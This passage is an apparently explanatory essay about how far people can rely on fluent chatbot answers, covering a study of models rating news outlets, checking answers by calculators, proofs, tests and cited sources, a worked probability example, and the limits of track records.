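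Walter Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a related danger, that plausibility may replace judgment. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compares six models' ratings of the reliability of news outlets with ratings from professional organisations. Non-experts also followed the same procedure as the models, choosing criteria, looking up content and justifying a rating. The models' ratings often agreed with those of the professionals, but the models used different criteria from people and seemed to rely more on associations between words. The researchers coined the term "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when surface plausibility replaces verification.

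A reliabilist might not be troubled by this, since ratings that usually match the experts' are useful however a model arrives at them. But a method based on vocabulary will fail in unusual cases, such as a careful hoax site that uses all the vocabulary of serious journalism, and those are the sites its user most needs to recognise. The study is better evidence about how models judge than about illusions in readers, which the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues test more directly.

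### Checks from outside

Readers don't have to rely on fluency when they can check an answer by other means. Some answers are much easier to check than to find. If a model claims that 8,633 is 89 times 97, anyone with a calculator can confirm it in seconds, whether the model calculated, remembered or guessed it. Formal proofs are the most powerful example, and running good tests on a model's code provides a similar check. If a model makes a claim about what a document says and quotes the passage, the reader can check the claim almost as easily by looking the passage up.

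How much a check helps depends on how rarely it passes a wrong answer. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on some kind of question, and looking up the cited source confirms 95% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. An answer that passes has a probability of

(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.97.

If the user instead asks a second model that has learned many of the same misconceptions, it might approve 60% of the wrong answers. The result is then only about 0.86, even though the second opinion may be just as fluent and seem just as independent.

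Track records cover many more questions than proofs do, but they are averages. A model that does well on exam questions may do less well when a patient gives a muddled description of his symptoms, and a company may replace the model behind a chatbot without users noticing. Checking an answer also takes time, and people often ask a chatbot to save time. The man with the two medicines can reasonably accept a quick answer about when a pharmacy closes, but he should read the leaflet or ask the pharmacist before he takes the tablets.

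For some answers no such check exists. Someone who asks which of two jobs to accept can verify the salaries and the length of the commute, but not the advice itself. The advice can still give her reasons to consider, and she can judge whether they are good ones without taking the model's word for anything, much as she would with a friend who knows nothing about either company.
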